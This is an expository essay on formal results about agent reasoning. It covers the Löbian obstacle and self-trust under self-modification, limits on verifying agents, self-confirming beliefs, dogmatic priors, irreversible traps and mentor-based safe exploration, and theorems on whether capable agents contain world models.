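People trust their own reasoning without proof that it is sound, and the forum post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that artificial agents can too. A formal system consists of symbols and rules for manipulating them. Whether its conclusions are true depends on what the symbols refer to, which the system can't determine by itself. A chess program that doesn't know about castling may reason correctly from the rules it has and still reach false conclusions about chess.

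The author concludes that every agent that uses its reasoning must already believe, outside its logic, that the reasoning is sound. The agent is not certain of this belief and revises it when its conclusions turn out to be false. The author argues that this belief covers proofs from any source, so agent A can trust a proof in T from agent B as much as one of its own.

Abram Demski objected in the comments that this doesn't specify a new agent. If A's belief that T is sound affects what A concludes, then A is using a stronger system, T plus "T is sound". It can trust agents that use T, but not agents that share its extra belief, so it still can't trust itself. If the belief also covers itself, as in "T plus this belief is sound", the system is usually inconsistent. And if the belief doesn't affect A's reasoning or actions, A is the agent that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described, and their result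 still applies to it.

The author replied that B's beliefs don't matter as long as B produces only valid proofs in T. That is a fair answer for a subordinate that only writes proofs. It doesn't help with a successor that must approve its own successors, or with an agent's own later decisions, because these depend on the belief that the author places outside the logic.

Demski seems right about the theorem, which a different interpretation can't change. The post makes a good point that an agent doesn't have to prove its reasoning is sound before it acts. But an agent that acts without such a proof needs a different rule for choosing actions, and the post doesn't supply one.

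### Self-trust for agents that maximise expected value

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives such a rule. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected value and doesn't need a proof that it will work. In the paper, an agent trusts its later self if it never strictly prefers to modify that later self.

The agent follows updateless decision theory, so it responds to each observation with the action it would have wanted to commit to before observing anything. In one version, it chooses its whole policy at once. If the environment responds only to what the agent does, the agent can't do better by rewriting itself than by choosing the better policy from the start. Demski and colleagues consider this result unsatisfying because no powerful agent could plan every response in a single calculation.

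In the other version the agent chooses each response separately, which can leave it with less than it could have got. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice and can't remember its first choice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it gives probability q to its other choice being red, it expects 5q dollars from pressing red and 10(1 − q) from pressing green, so it presses red whenever q is above 2/3. If it is certain each time that its other choice is red, it presses red twice and gets the $5 it expected. Such an agent would gain by rewriting itself, so a theorem about self-trust needs an assumption that excludes such cases.

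Suppose now that an action m would rewrite the agent so that it later does a. Write V for expected value. The proof compares m with the ordinary actions that leave the agent unchanged:

The value of *m*, V(*m*), is at most the value of the best action now. V(*m*) equals the value of pretending to do *m* now and doing *a* later, which is at most the value of the best pair of actions now and later. The value of that pair is at most the value of taking the best action now and then whatever action the agent's rule selects, which equals the value of the best action now.

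The first line assumes that the environment doesn't reward or punish self-modification itself. The second holds because the best pair is at least as good as any other. The last assumes that the agent knows its own decision rule and that its separate choices fit together, unlike the choices in the button example. The agent doesn't have to know which action it will take later, so the proof also applies to successors whose choices are hard to predict.

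The third line is the weak point because it requires the agent to value its unknown later choice at least as highly as if it had already found the best pair. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing what it is, which a bounded agent usually can't do. They also acknowledge that each self-modification in the theorem can change only one response, and they describe their results as mathematical sketches.

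A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows for errors at this step. If the agent undervalues its later choice by at most ε, it prefers a self-modification by at most ε, because the remaining steps don't amplify the error. Errors about the agent's own rule and about how its choices fit together add to ε. The paper then uses the auction agents of Oesterheld and colleagues, which learn from rewards, to argue that the average error shrinks to zero.

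Large errors can still occur at ever longer intervals. If the agent is badly wrong on days 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and right on all the others, it has been wrong on only 0.4% of days by day 1,000. But it wants to rewrite itself on each of those days, and the theorem may no longer apply to the rewritten agent.

The main version of the result also assumes that the agent's choice now and its choice later are independent. Suppose one action is worth 0.9 or 0.2, depending on what the agent does later, and another is worth 0.8 or 0.1. The first is worth more whichever later choice the agent makes. But if the agent expects the first action to come with the worse later choice and the second with the better one, it values them at 0.2 and 0.8 and picks the second. According to the paper, we can drop independence by either assuming directly that the agent's present action is the best match for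 each later choice or requiring the agent to explore.

All of these theorems concern what the agent prefers by its own estimates. An agent with a badly wrong model of its environment could meet their conditions, trust itself completely and still fail.

Existing software that modifies itself relies on tests. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues study coding agents that edit their own code. Earlier methods favoured the versions that scored highest on programming benchmarks, but Wang and colleagues found that an agent's score doesn't match its potential for further self-improvement. Testing one successor can therefore be a poor way to predict how well later ones will do.

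### Why no procedure can check every agent

Even designers, who reason about an agent from outside, cannot write a program that correctly determines, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will reach its goal.

This follows from the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that ran the checker on itself and then did the opposite of what the checker predicted.

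No procedure can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will reach its goal, because such a procedure would also solve the halting problem. For any program M, we can build an environment with a gate that opens when M stops. An agent that wants to get to the other side waits at the gate and walks through when it opens, so it reaches its goal exactly when M stops. The same problem arises if the agent runs M itself. If the environment contains only a button, and the agent runs M to the end before pressing it, the agent presses the button exactly when M stops.

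For any sound proof system, there are agents that never reach their goals and whose failure the system can't prove. If an agent in a known, deterministic environment reaches its goal, we can confirm this by running a simulation until it does. If a sound system could also prove the failure of every agent that fails, we could search for such a proof while the simulation runs. One of the two would always finish, which would give us a general procedure for deciding whether an agent reaches its goal, and Turing showed that no such procedure exists.

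Guarantees of success are still possible because they don't have to cover every agent and environment. A designer can decide whether an agent reaches its goal within a stated number of steps by simulating that many steps. Without a deadline, the designer can still decide this if the agent and the environment are finite and deterministic. If each has 1,000 possible states, there are a million combinations. After a million steps, the agent has either reached its goal or repeated a combination, in which case it will repeat the same loop forever. Real computers have finite memory, so this method applies to them in principle, but even one kilobyte has about 10^2466 possible states.

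A designer can avoid searching through the states by choosing an agent and a class of environments that make the proof easy. Horswill's progress function allows such a proof for the robot Polly. The function's value falls by a fixed amount at every step, so it must reach zero in any building of the right kind.

An agent can sometimes use such a proof itself. Suppose the courier knows that every wrong road is a dead end, and that its own program always turns back at a dead end and takes the other road. It can then prove before leaving that it will arrive after at most ten wrong turns. The proof doesn't assume that any of the courier's later sums will be right, so Löb's theorem doesn't rule it out. A courier that acts only on proof can therefore set off even though it knows it will probably get some of the sums wrong.

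## Mistakes that are never corrected: traps and self-confirming beliefs

The courier discovers its wrong turns when it hits dead ends, and can go back, but experience doesn't always correct mistakes. A false belief can keep an agent from trying the one action that would refute it. An agent that does try the action may end up in a trap, a state from which it can no longer reach its goal.

### Beliefs that prevent their own test

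Suppose an agent chooses between two options in every round. The safe option gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0.7, but the agent believes it gives 0.4. The agent therefore always takes the safe option and gets 0.5, as it predicted. This is 0.2 less per round than the best policy would get, or 200 less after 1,000 rounds. As with the agent that kept taking $5 instead of $10, every prediction it tests comes true, but it never tests its belief about the other option.

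A less certain agent would escape the trap. Suppose it thinks the other option pays either 0.1 or 0.7, with equal probability, and that a single try would reveal which. The average is still 0.4, so trying it loses 0.1 on average in that round. But half the time the agent would then gain 0.2 in every later round, an average gain of 0.1 per round. Trying it is worthwhile if at least two rounds remain afterward. In this example, the mistake lasts only if the agent is sure of its belief or cares too little about later rounds.

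*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) describes the same problem in games. Each player does what is best given their beliefs about the others. Those beliefs are right about everything that happens in play, but may be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently. For example, a shopkeeper who wrongly believes that any price cut would start a ruinous price war keeps prices high and never learns that the belief is wrong.

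Such beliefs can survive even if the agent's hypotheses include the truth. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (2026) shows that there are typically many of them. One of its examples applies to a worker whose output is 10 + 10x at effort x, plus random noise, and whose effort costs x²/2. The best effort is 10, which earns 110 − 50 = 60 on average. Suppose the worker believes that output is 34 + 6x. The best effort would then seem to be 6, with an expected output of 34 + 36 = 70. The true average at that effort is also 10 + 60 = 70, so the worker sees nothing wrong, despite earning 70 − 18 = 52 per round, 8 less than at the best effort. Any other level of effort would eventually reveal the mistake, but the worker sees no reason to try one.

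### Priors that forbid exploration

More computing power doesn't solve this problem. AIXI, an idealised agent devised by Marcus Hutter, has unlimited computing power. It gives some probability to every computable environment, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and chooses the action with the highest expected discounted reward. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that the wrong starting probabilities can make AIXI follow almost any policy forever.

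To build what they call a dogmatic prior, Leike and Hutter start with an ordinary prior and pick any computable policy, such as "always take the safe option". They then add an environment that behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent deviates. They give this environment a probability of 1/(1 + ε) and leave the remaining ε/(1 + ε) to the ordinary prior.

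With ε = 0.4, the agent believes there is a 71% chance that departing from the policy will ruin it. If receiving the maximum reward forever is worth 1, departing is worth at most 0.29. The safe option is worth 0.5, so the agent stays with it. Its 71% belief never changes, because both hypotheses predict the same observations as long as it obeys the policy. In general, the agent obeys whenever the policy's expected value under the ordinary prior is greater than ε.

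Caring about the future helped the agent that was unsure between 0.1 and 0.7, but here it makes things worse. In Leike and Hutter's example, AIXI has to predict a sequence of bits, and a dogmatic prior can keep it on a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than tossing a coin. If AIXI cares only about its next reward, it learns to predict the sequence, because the threat of later punishment doesn't deter it.

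A dogmatic prior is hard to dismiss as artificial. AIXI's prior usually favours environments that short programs can describe, but which programs are short depends on the programming language. Leike and Hutter consider the languages behind their bad priors unnatural, though they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring a language to be easy to translate into doesn't exclude these languages, because with ε = 0.25, a program in the ordinary language needs only two extra bits to run in the dogmatic one. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, extends the result to other classes of environments by pairing each environment with a copy that punishes departures from the policy.

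AIXI still learns to predict the results of its own policy correctly. Like the car that proved that the faster road was slower, it sees no evidence against its choice.

### When every available model is false

A bounded agent often has no true hypothesis to find, because the real environment is too complicated to be on its list. In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk studied what happens to Bayesian beliefs in this case. They settle on the models that are closest to the truth in a particular sense. If Q(y) is the true probability of an observation y, and Q_θ(y) is its probability under model θ, the distance is

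K(θ) = the sum over y of Q(y) ln[Q(y)/Q_θ(y)],

which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. After t observations, the odds of model 1 against model 2 have typically changed by a factor of about exp(t[K(2) − K(1)]).

For example, suppose a gambling machine pays 1 unit 70% of the time and nothing otherwise, and the agent considers only two hypotheses about how often it pays, 50% and 80%. Their distances from the truth are about 0.082 and 0.028. After 100 plays with 70 wins, an agent that started out undecided favours 80% by more than 200 to 1. If another machine always paid 0.75, the agent would keep playing the first one and earn 0.05 less per round on average. It could count its wins and see that they fall short of 80%, but it has no hypothesis that fits them better.

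Berk's result concerns an observer, but an agent's actions also determine which data it gets, and so which model fits best. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define a steady state for this case. A policy is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if it is optimal given the agent's beliefs, and those beliefs give positive probability only to the models that best fit the data the policy produces. They prove that if behaviour settles down, it settles on such an equilibrium. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026) extends the definition to agents that choose their actions by other rules.

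*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) points out that self-confirming beliefs have to match what the agent observes, but Berk–Nash beliefs only have to fit better than the alternatives. Constant testing may therefore fail to correct Berk–Nash beliefs. In an example from Esponda and Pouzo, a seller with no costs can charge 2 or 10. On average it sells 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one, earning 68 or 20. It believes that sales follow a line a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The true line through the two points, 42 − 4 × price, is outside this range.

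If the seller always charges 2, only the line 40 − 3 × price fits. This line predicts sales of 10 at the higher price, for earnings of 100, so the seller raises its price. If it always charges 10, every line that fits predicts earnings of at least 53 at the lower price, so the seller lowers its price again. In the only equilibrium, the seller charges 2 in 35 rounds out of 36 and 10 in the remaining one. It then believes in the line 40 − (10/3) × price, under which both prices earn about 66.7. It never learns to avoid the higher price, and loses an average of 48/36, or about 1.33, per round.

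False models can also be harmless. Esponda and Pouzo consider workers who don't realise that their tax rate rises with income. Suppose the tax on an income of z is z²/10. Someone who earns 2 pays 0.4, which is 20% of their income, but pays about 40% on any small amount they earn beyond that. A worker who mistakes the average rate for the rate on extra income works too hard. Another worker fits a straight line to past tax bills. If random variations in income follow a normal distribution, the line's slope equals the average rate on extra income, so this worker chooses the right effort even though the line is wrong.

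To guarantee that an agent will do well, a designer has to show that its false models are harmless. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) analyses agents that pick a model at random according to their beliefs and do what it recommends. Without further assumptions about how the models are wrong, these agents' average regret is not guaranteed to fall, even in the long run. It can reach zero only if their beliefs settle on a model that recommends the truly best action.

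### Learning that makes decisions worse

*Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) describes an overconfident team member who would have done better not to learn from the team's results. Disappointed by the results, the agent blames the other members and takes over more of their work. This makes the results worse, which seems to confirm that the others are incompetent.

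In a simple version of the model, average output is

ability + circumstances − loss,

where the loss depends on how far the agent's action is from the one that suits the circumstances. In the team, the circumstances are how good the others are, and the action is how much work to leave to them. Suppose that ability and circumstances are both 0, so the best action is also 0, and that each unit of distance from it costs 0.8. The agent is certain that its ability is 1. It starts with the right action and expects an output of 1, but gets 0. To explain this, it concludes that the circumstances are −0.56, because 1 − 0.56 − 0.8 × 0.56 is about 0. It then adjusts its action to −0.56, which really does reduce output.

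If the agent keeps each action long enough to learn its average result before changing it, the process continues as follows.

| Stage | Action | Average output | New belief about circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.56 |
| 2 | −0.56 | −0.44 | −1.05 |
| 3 | −1.05 | −0.84 | −1.49 |
| 4 | −1.49 | −1.19 | −1.88 |
| Limit | −5 | −4 | −5 |

In the limit the agent predicts its output perfectly, since 1 − 5 = −4. It loses 4 per round because it overestimated its ability by 1. If its action had stayed fixed at 0, its belief would have stopped at −0.56 and it would have lost nothing.

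The agent ends up further from the best action when mistakes reduce output more. Its action would settle at −2 if each unit of distance reduced output by 0.5, and at −10 if each unit reduced it by 0.9. Underconfidence does much less damage. An agent that believed its ability was −1 would see better results than it expected and conclude that the circumstances were good. Acting on this belief would lower its output, which would bring the belief back towards the truth. If each unit of distance reduced output by 0.8, its action would settle at 0.56 and it would lose only 0.44.

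These results assume that the agent never revises its opinion of itself. Heidhues and colleagues defend this assumption by citing psychological evidence that people resist doing so. The results also depend on how ability affects the best action. If output depends only on effort and the team's total ability, the agent underestimates the others by just enough to offset its overconfidence, so it still chooses the right effort. In the laboratory study *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, letting overconfident people experiment and gather information didn't help them and sometimes made things worse, which supports the theory.

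### Tests that the agent cannot survive

In many of these examples, an agent with better hypotheses could correct its mistake just by trying the other options now and then, but some actions have permanent effects.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of two actions leads to a high reward forever and the other to a low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. If the rewards are 1 and 0 and the agent picks the first action with probability p, it gets p on average if that action leads to Heaven and 1 − p if it leads to Hell. One of these numbers is at most 1/2, so no policy guarantees more than half of the possible reward.

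An agent that survives its first few tries of a dangerous action must still decide whether to keep trying it. Suppose each try carries a 1% risk of destroying the agent. It survives 100 tries with probability 0.37 and 500 tries with probability 0.007. If it never stops trying, it is certain to be destroyed eventually, however long it waits between tries. But if it stops after 500 tries, it will never find out whether the 501st would have brought a great reward.

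Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) formalise this dilemma in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They study strongly asymptotically optimal agents, whose value converges to the best possible in every computable environment. They prove that, with probability 1, such an agent is either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it eventually stops getting recognisable opportunities to destroy itself. They assume that the true environment contains no "heaven", where the agent could get nearly maximal rewards forever.

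The proof first shows that an agent with the guarantee must try every computable course of action infinitely often, as long as suitable situations keep arising. If it gave up on one after n tries despite getting more chances, it would also give up in a second environment that is identical except that the next try brings maximal rewards forever, because its observations would be the same in both. There it would forever fall short of the maximum, which breaks the guarantee. If one such course of action destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, the agent survives n separate tries with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls to zero as n grows.

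Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that are optimal only on average over time. It covers opportunities that make up more than a vanishing fraction of the agent's time.

An agent can be asymptotically optimal and still do badly, because the standard compares it only with the best it could do from its present position. An agent in a trap is optimal if nothing it does there makes any difference. Cohen and colleagues chose the word "incapacitated" because an advanced agent with no means of destroying itself would usually have lost many other abilities too. But an agent also meets the condition if someone has blocked every way for it to destroy itself, so the theorem doesn't imply that every curious agent comes to harm.

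Agents that give up the guarantee can stop exploring, at the risk of missing something better. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which action 0 always pays 0.5, and action 1 pays nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that action 1 will never pay, and it discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. Trying action 1 at the very start is worth it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 102/103 sure that action 1 will never pay. Another try is then worth at most

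(102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455,

which is less than 0.5. If action 1 starts paying at step 150, the agent loses half the available reward from then on, even though it has reasoned perfectly from its prior.

Simplified models can hide traps. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) considers planners that predict only the average result of an action. It constructs two environments with the same averages. In both, a crossing leads to the goal in T time units, but in one of them the crossing also has a probability p of leading somewhere the agent can't leave. The planner can't distinguish the two environments, so it behaves the same way at the crossing in both. If an episode lasts L units, the time the planner loses in the two environments adds up to at least p(L − T)/2, rounded down. With L = 200, T = 50 and p = 0.2, that is 15 units. A planner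 that kept track of each possible outcome could tell the environments apart.

### Assuming that mistakes are reversible

Most learning theory avoids the dilemma by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake. The designer may reset the agent after each episode, or every state may be reachable from every other. The agents that tried one printer strategy after another likewise needed a forgiving goal, so that they could still succeed after a strategy failed. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) observes that most methods with guarantees assume either that no mistake is fatal or that many fatal mistakes are acceptable during training.

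That assumption is reasonable for a game or a simulation, but not for a courier whose van can fall into a river. A designer can sometimes make it true for a while. Cohen and colleagues compare this to the way parents try to keep a child's surroundings safe enough that the child might break an arm while exploring but won't die. By the time the child leaves home, it should know which unfamiliar things are too dangerous to investigate.

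### Asking a trusted adviser

An agent can also learn about dangerous actions by watching someone who knows how to avoid them. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that sometimes lets a mentor choose its actions, and is more likely to do so the more it expects to learn. Because its prior leaves only a finite amount to learn, the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position.

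In a simulation on a 10 × 10 grid with randomly placed traps, an agent called Mentee could defer to a mentor that knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred on about 7% of steps. It got more reward than the mentor, and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

The guarantee assumes that Mentee's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's policy, and that the period over which it cares about future reward doesn't keep growing. The guarantee covers only reward, and Mentee can still destroy itself if it wrongly judges an action safe when it isn't deferring to the mentor. Mentee is also an idealised Bayesian agent that considers every computable environment, which takes far more computing power than a bounded agent has.

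*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) measures success by multiplying together the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, because small risks add up over many rounds. It shows that, in general, an agent either constantly asks a mentor for help or almost certainly causes a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn when mistakes are harmless, the agent can get ever closer to the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe while asking less and less often.

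Plaut and colleagues (2025) extend this to agents that must also earn rewards, in environments with infinitely many states and no resets. They prove that the agent's average regret relative to the mentor and its rate of asking for help both fall to zero. Their main assumption is that what an agent learns in one state also applies to similar states, though less reliably the more the states differ. The agent can then recognise an unfamiliar state and ask for help before acting.

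Progress may be very slow. If it takes n numbers to describe a state, the bound on total regret over T steps grows roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Halving the bound on average regret therefore takes about 2^(2n+2) times as many steps, which is 16 times for n = 1 and about four million times for n = 10.

Earlier guarantees of this kind covered only finitely many states. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, the adviser only has to avoid unsafe actions and have some chance of taking the best one, and the agent can then learn to do better than the adviser. But the agent still depends on someone who already knows which actions are safe.

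### Pessimism about untested actions

Without an adviser, an agent can assume the worst about anything it hasn't tried. But this brings back the problem of the safe option, because the agent will never learn that the untested action yields 0.7. To make progress, it needs some reason to think that a particular test can't do much harm.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) describes an agent that uses the similarity between situations to limit its losses. In each round the agent sees a situation and either acts or abstains. Abstaining always has a payoff of 0. Acting has a payoff of at most 1, but the possible loss is unlimited. The agent knows that acting has a payoff above 0 in one completely familiar situation, and that the payoff changes by at most L per unit of distance from it. At distance d, the agent therefore can't lose more than L × d by acting. It can experiment near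 the familiar situation without risking a large loss, and it stops acting wherever the evidence shows that acting does harm. It experiments in a wider region when it has more rounds in total, because a longer run can absorb larger losses.

If situations arise independently from a fixed distribution, the average regret falls to zero. But if every situation is very unfamiliar, caution no longer helps. Suppose there are T rounds and every situation is at distance T. Acting might give a reward of 1 everywhere, or it might cause a loss of LT − 1 each time. If both are equally likely and the agent never acts, its expected regret is T/2. If it acts even once, its expected regret is at least (LT − 1)/2. Either way, regret grows in proportion to T. As with adviser-based methods, the bound also gets much worse as situations take more numbers to describe.

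Liaw and Plaut's method also needs a safe way to abstain, such as a courier leaving a parcel at the depot. A driver halfway across a flooded road has no such option, because doing nothing there is unsafe.

### Calculating before acting

An agent can correct a logical error without a dangerous test. A courier that is unsure whether its loaded van is under a bridge's weight limit can add up the weights of the parcels before it crosses. If its first estimate was wrong, the correction takes only a few minutes. The courier has to know the weights and have time to add them up. It also has to doubt its estimate, because a courier that is certain the van is light enough sees no reason to do the sum.

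## How much an agent that succeeds must get right

If an agent's model of its environment is only slightly wrong, the agent can lose only a limited amount. Conversely, some theorems show how accurate an agent's model must be if the agent reliably reaches many goals.

### The good regulator theorem

The best-known theorem of this kind comes from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a regulator that responds to events in a system, as an airport's control tower responds to the positions of aircraft. The system's state s and the regulator's response r determine an outcome. A regulator is optimal if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to the same state in the same way, so r = h(s) for some rule h.

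An optimal regulator produces only one outcome in each state. If it sometimes produced outcome A and sometimes outcome B in the same state, it could make outcomes more predictable by always producing whichever is more common overall. If several responses lead to the same outcome in a state, the regulator may as well always use one of them.

Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because the rule h determines its response from the system's state. But if one response works equally well in every state, the simplest optimal regulator always gives that response, and h carries no information about the state. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof assumes the regulator observes the state perfectly, so a regulator that just copied the state would also count as a model. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*,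 concludes that the theorem provides no evidence that agents need internal models, because its definition of a model also covers systems that don't use one.

### Reading probabilities from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a more substantial result about agents that can pursue many goals in one environment. The result assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can observe them and get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of moving between states don't change over time.

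A sub-goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is a list of sub-goals to complete in order, and its depth is the number of sub-goals. For a cleaning robot, "clean the kitchen, then clean the living room, then return to the charger" has depth 3. A composite goal is a choice between several lists, such as cleaning the two rooms in either order, and its depth is that of the longest list.

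An agent has failure rate δ up to depth d if its chance of achieving each composite goal up to that depth is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best policy achieves such a goal with probability 0.6, an agent with δ = 0.5 must achieve it with probability at least 0.3.

Suppose that a courier who asks for a van at a depot gets one with probability p. An observer who wants to recover p from the courier's behaviour can give it a composite goal with two options:

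- turn left first, and then get a van on at most k of the next 100 requests;
- turn right first, and then get a van on more than k of them.

The courier can always return to the depot, so the number of vans it gets, X, depends only on p. Its best chance of success is P(X ≤ k) if it turns left and P(X > k) if it turns right. If p = 0.3, P(X ≤ 29) is about 0.46 and P(X ≤ 30) is about 0.55. A perfect agent therefore turns right when k is 29 and left when k is 30. An observer who raises k one step at a time sees this switch and estimates p as 30/100. The observer needs only the first turn for each k, so the courier never has to make the requests. Repeating this for every state, action and result gives a complete model of the environment.

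An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. With δ = 0.5, the courier can choose an option only if its chance of success is at least half that of the other. It can't turn left when k is 27, because turning left succeeds with probability 0.30 and turning right with probability 0.70. It also can't turn right when k is 32. The switch therefore comes between 28 and 32, and the estimate is within 0.02 of the truth, even though the courier may have only half the best possible chance of success.

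### How accurate the model has to be

In general, the observer's estimate satisfies

|estimate − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((d − 1)(1 − δ))].

The 100 requests give a depth of 201, because the first turn adds one sub-goal and each request adds two. The proof shows that at the k where the agent switches, P(X ≤ k) and P(X ≥ k) are both at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). This k must then be close to the average number of vans, by a version of Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random number falls far from its average.

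For p = 0.3, the bound gives these maximum errors:

| Depth d | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 201 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 2,001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The general bound of 0.06 in the table is looser than the 0.02 from the exact calculation for the courier. But even an agent whose chance of success is a tenth of the best possible must have quite accurate probabilities built into its choices if it keeps up that standard at depth 2,001.

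An agent can succeed while being wrong about rare events. If p = 0.01, the error bound at depth 201 with δ = 0.5 is 0.014, which is larger than p. With 50 requests, the courier gets no van with probability 0.61, so a perfect agent turns left for every k. An agent that wrongly believed vans never came would do the same. Some rare events, such as a bridge collapsing under the van, are also the most dangerous, but the theorem doesn't cover those because it assumes there are no traps.

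An agent that pursues only one-step goals has to know which action is most likely to bring about the desired result at the next step, but not how likely that result is. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of even a perfect agent of this kind reveal nothing about the size of any probability, because those choices would be equally good in an environment where every action had the same effect, whatever the probabilities were. Longer goals reveal more because the observer can vary the threshold k and so find out whether the probability p is above or below almost any fraction.

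### Recovering a model in practice

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave agents between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, then recovered the probabilities with a simpler method that compares a run of successes with a run of failures. For example, when p = 0.3, 10 vans in a row are about as likely as 34 refusals in a row, so p can be estimated from the lengths at which an agent switches between the two.

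| Steps of experience | Mean error, depth 10 | Mean error, depth 50 | Mean error, depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The method still worked because they did well on average. Going beyond depth 50 hardly helped, probably because the remaining error came from what the agents had learned. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each action about 100 times in each state, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries gives an average error of about 0.03.

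Richens and colleagues built these agents to plan with an explicit model, so the experiment shows that the method can recover an existing model, but it can't show that agents trained without one acquire one.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise, as long as δ is below 1/2. An agent that chooses its first turn by tossing a coin and then acts optimally always has at least half the best possible chance of success, so with δ = 1/2 its choices could reveal nothing. With 100 requests, p = 0.3 and δ = 0.2, the maximum error is about 0.08 for agents that randomise and 0.05 for those that don't.

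Cifuentes also drops the assumption that the agent can observe the state. Even an agent to which every place looks the same must choose its first turn as if it knew p. After that it can wander at random, because the goals have no deadline and it will eventually make enough requests. It may never find out whether it succeeded. Cifuentes acknowledges that this result depends on defining the goals in terms of the real states. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, an agent that always saw the same thing could be optimal without knowing anything about the environment. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

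### Coping with a changed environment

In an earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt considered an agent whose goal stays the same while its environment changes. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the new patients. To judge their risks well, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

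In the formal version, the agent makes a single decision and knows which change has occurred. If its regret is small after every change in a large class, an observer can recover an approximate causal model from its decisions. The limit on the model's error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small.

The observer again looks for the point where the agent switches. Suppose a courier should take the bridge unless a flood is more likely than not, and a flood normally has probability f. An engineer floods the bridge with probability q and otherwise leaves the river alone, so the total probability of a flood is q + (1 − q)f. If a perfect courier stops using the bridge when q passes 0.375, then 0.375 + 0.625f = 0.5, and the observer can infer that f = 0.2.

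Coping with changes in the environment requires knowledge that pursuing many goals doesn't. Suppose a warning light comes on whenever the river floods. To plan in the normal environment, the courier only needs to know that the light and the flood go together. But if someone might switch on the light by hand, the courier also has to know that the flood causes the light and not the other way round. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can be perfect at every goal in an unchanged environment without knowing which of two such linked events causes the other.

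The 2024 theorem covers only the parts of the environment that influence the agent's score. It also excludes some finely tuned cases, such as a variable that affects the spread of the score but not its average. The original proof applies only when the decision doesn't change the parts of the environment that matter, just as diagnosing an illness doesn't change it. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend further, and *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a later paper on that extension. The 2026 paper's planner uses a causal model to handle changes the agent doesn't know about, by keeping probabilities for both the current state and which change has occurred.

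### A recoverable model need not be a belief

Suppose a designer works out the best first turn for every goal and stores the answers in a table. An agent that follows the table meets the conditions of the 2025 theorem, and an observer can recover p from its choices, but the agent never represents p or reasons about it. Richens and colleagues accept this. Their theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the information in a model. It doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan, or what the agent knows.

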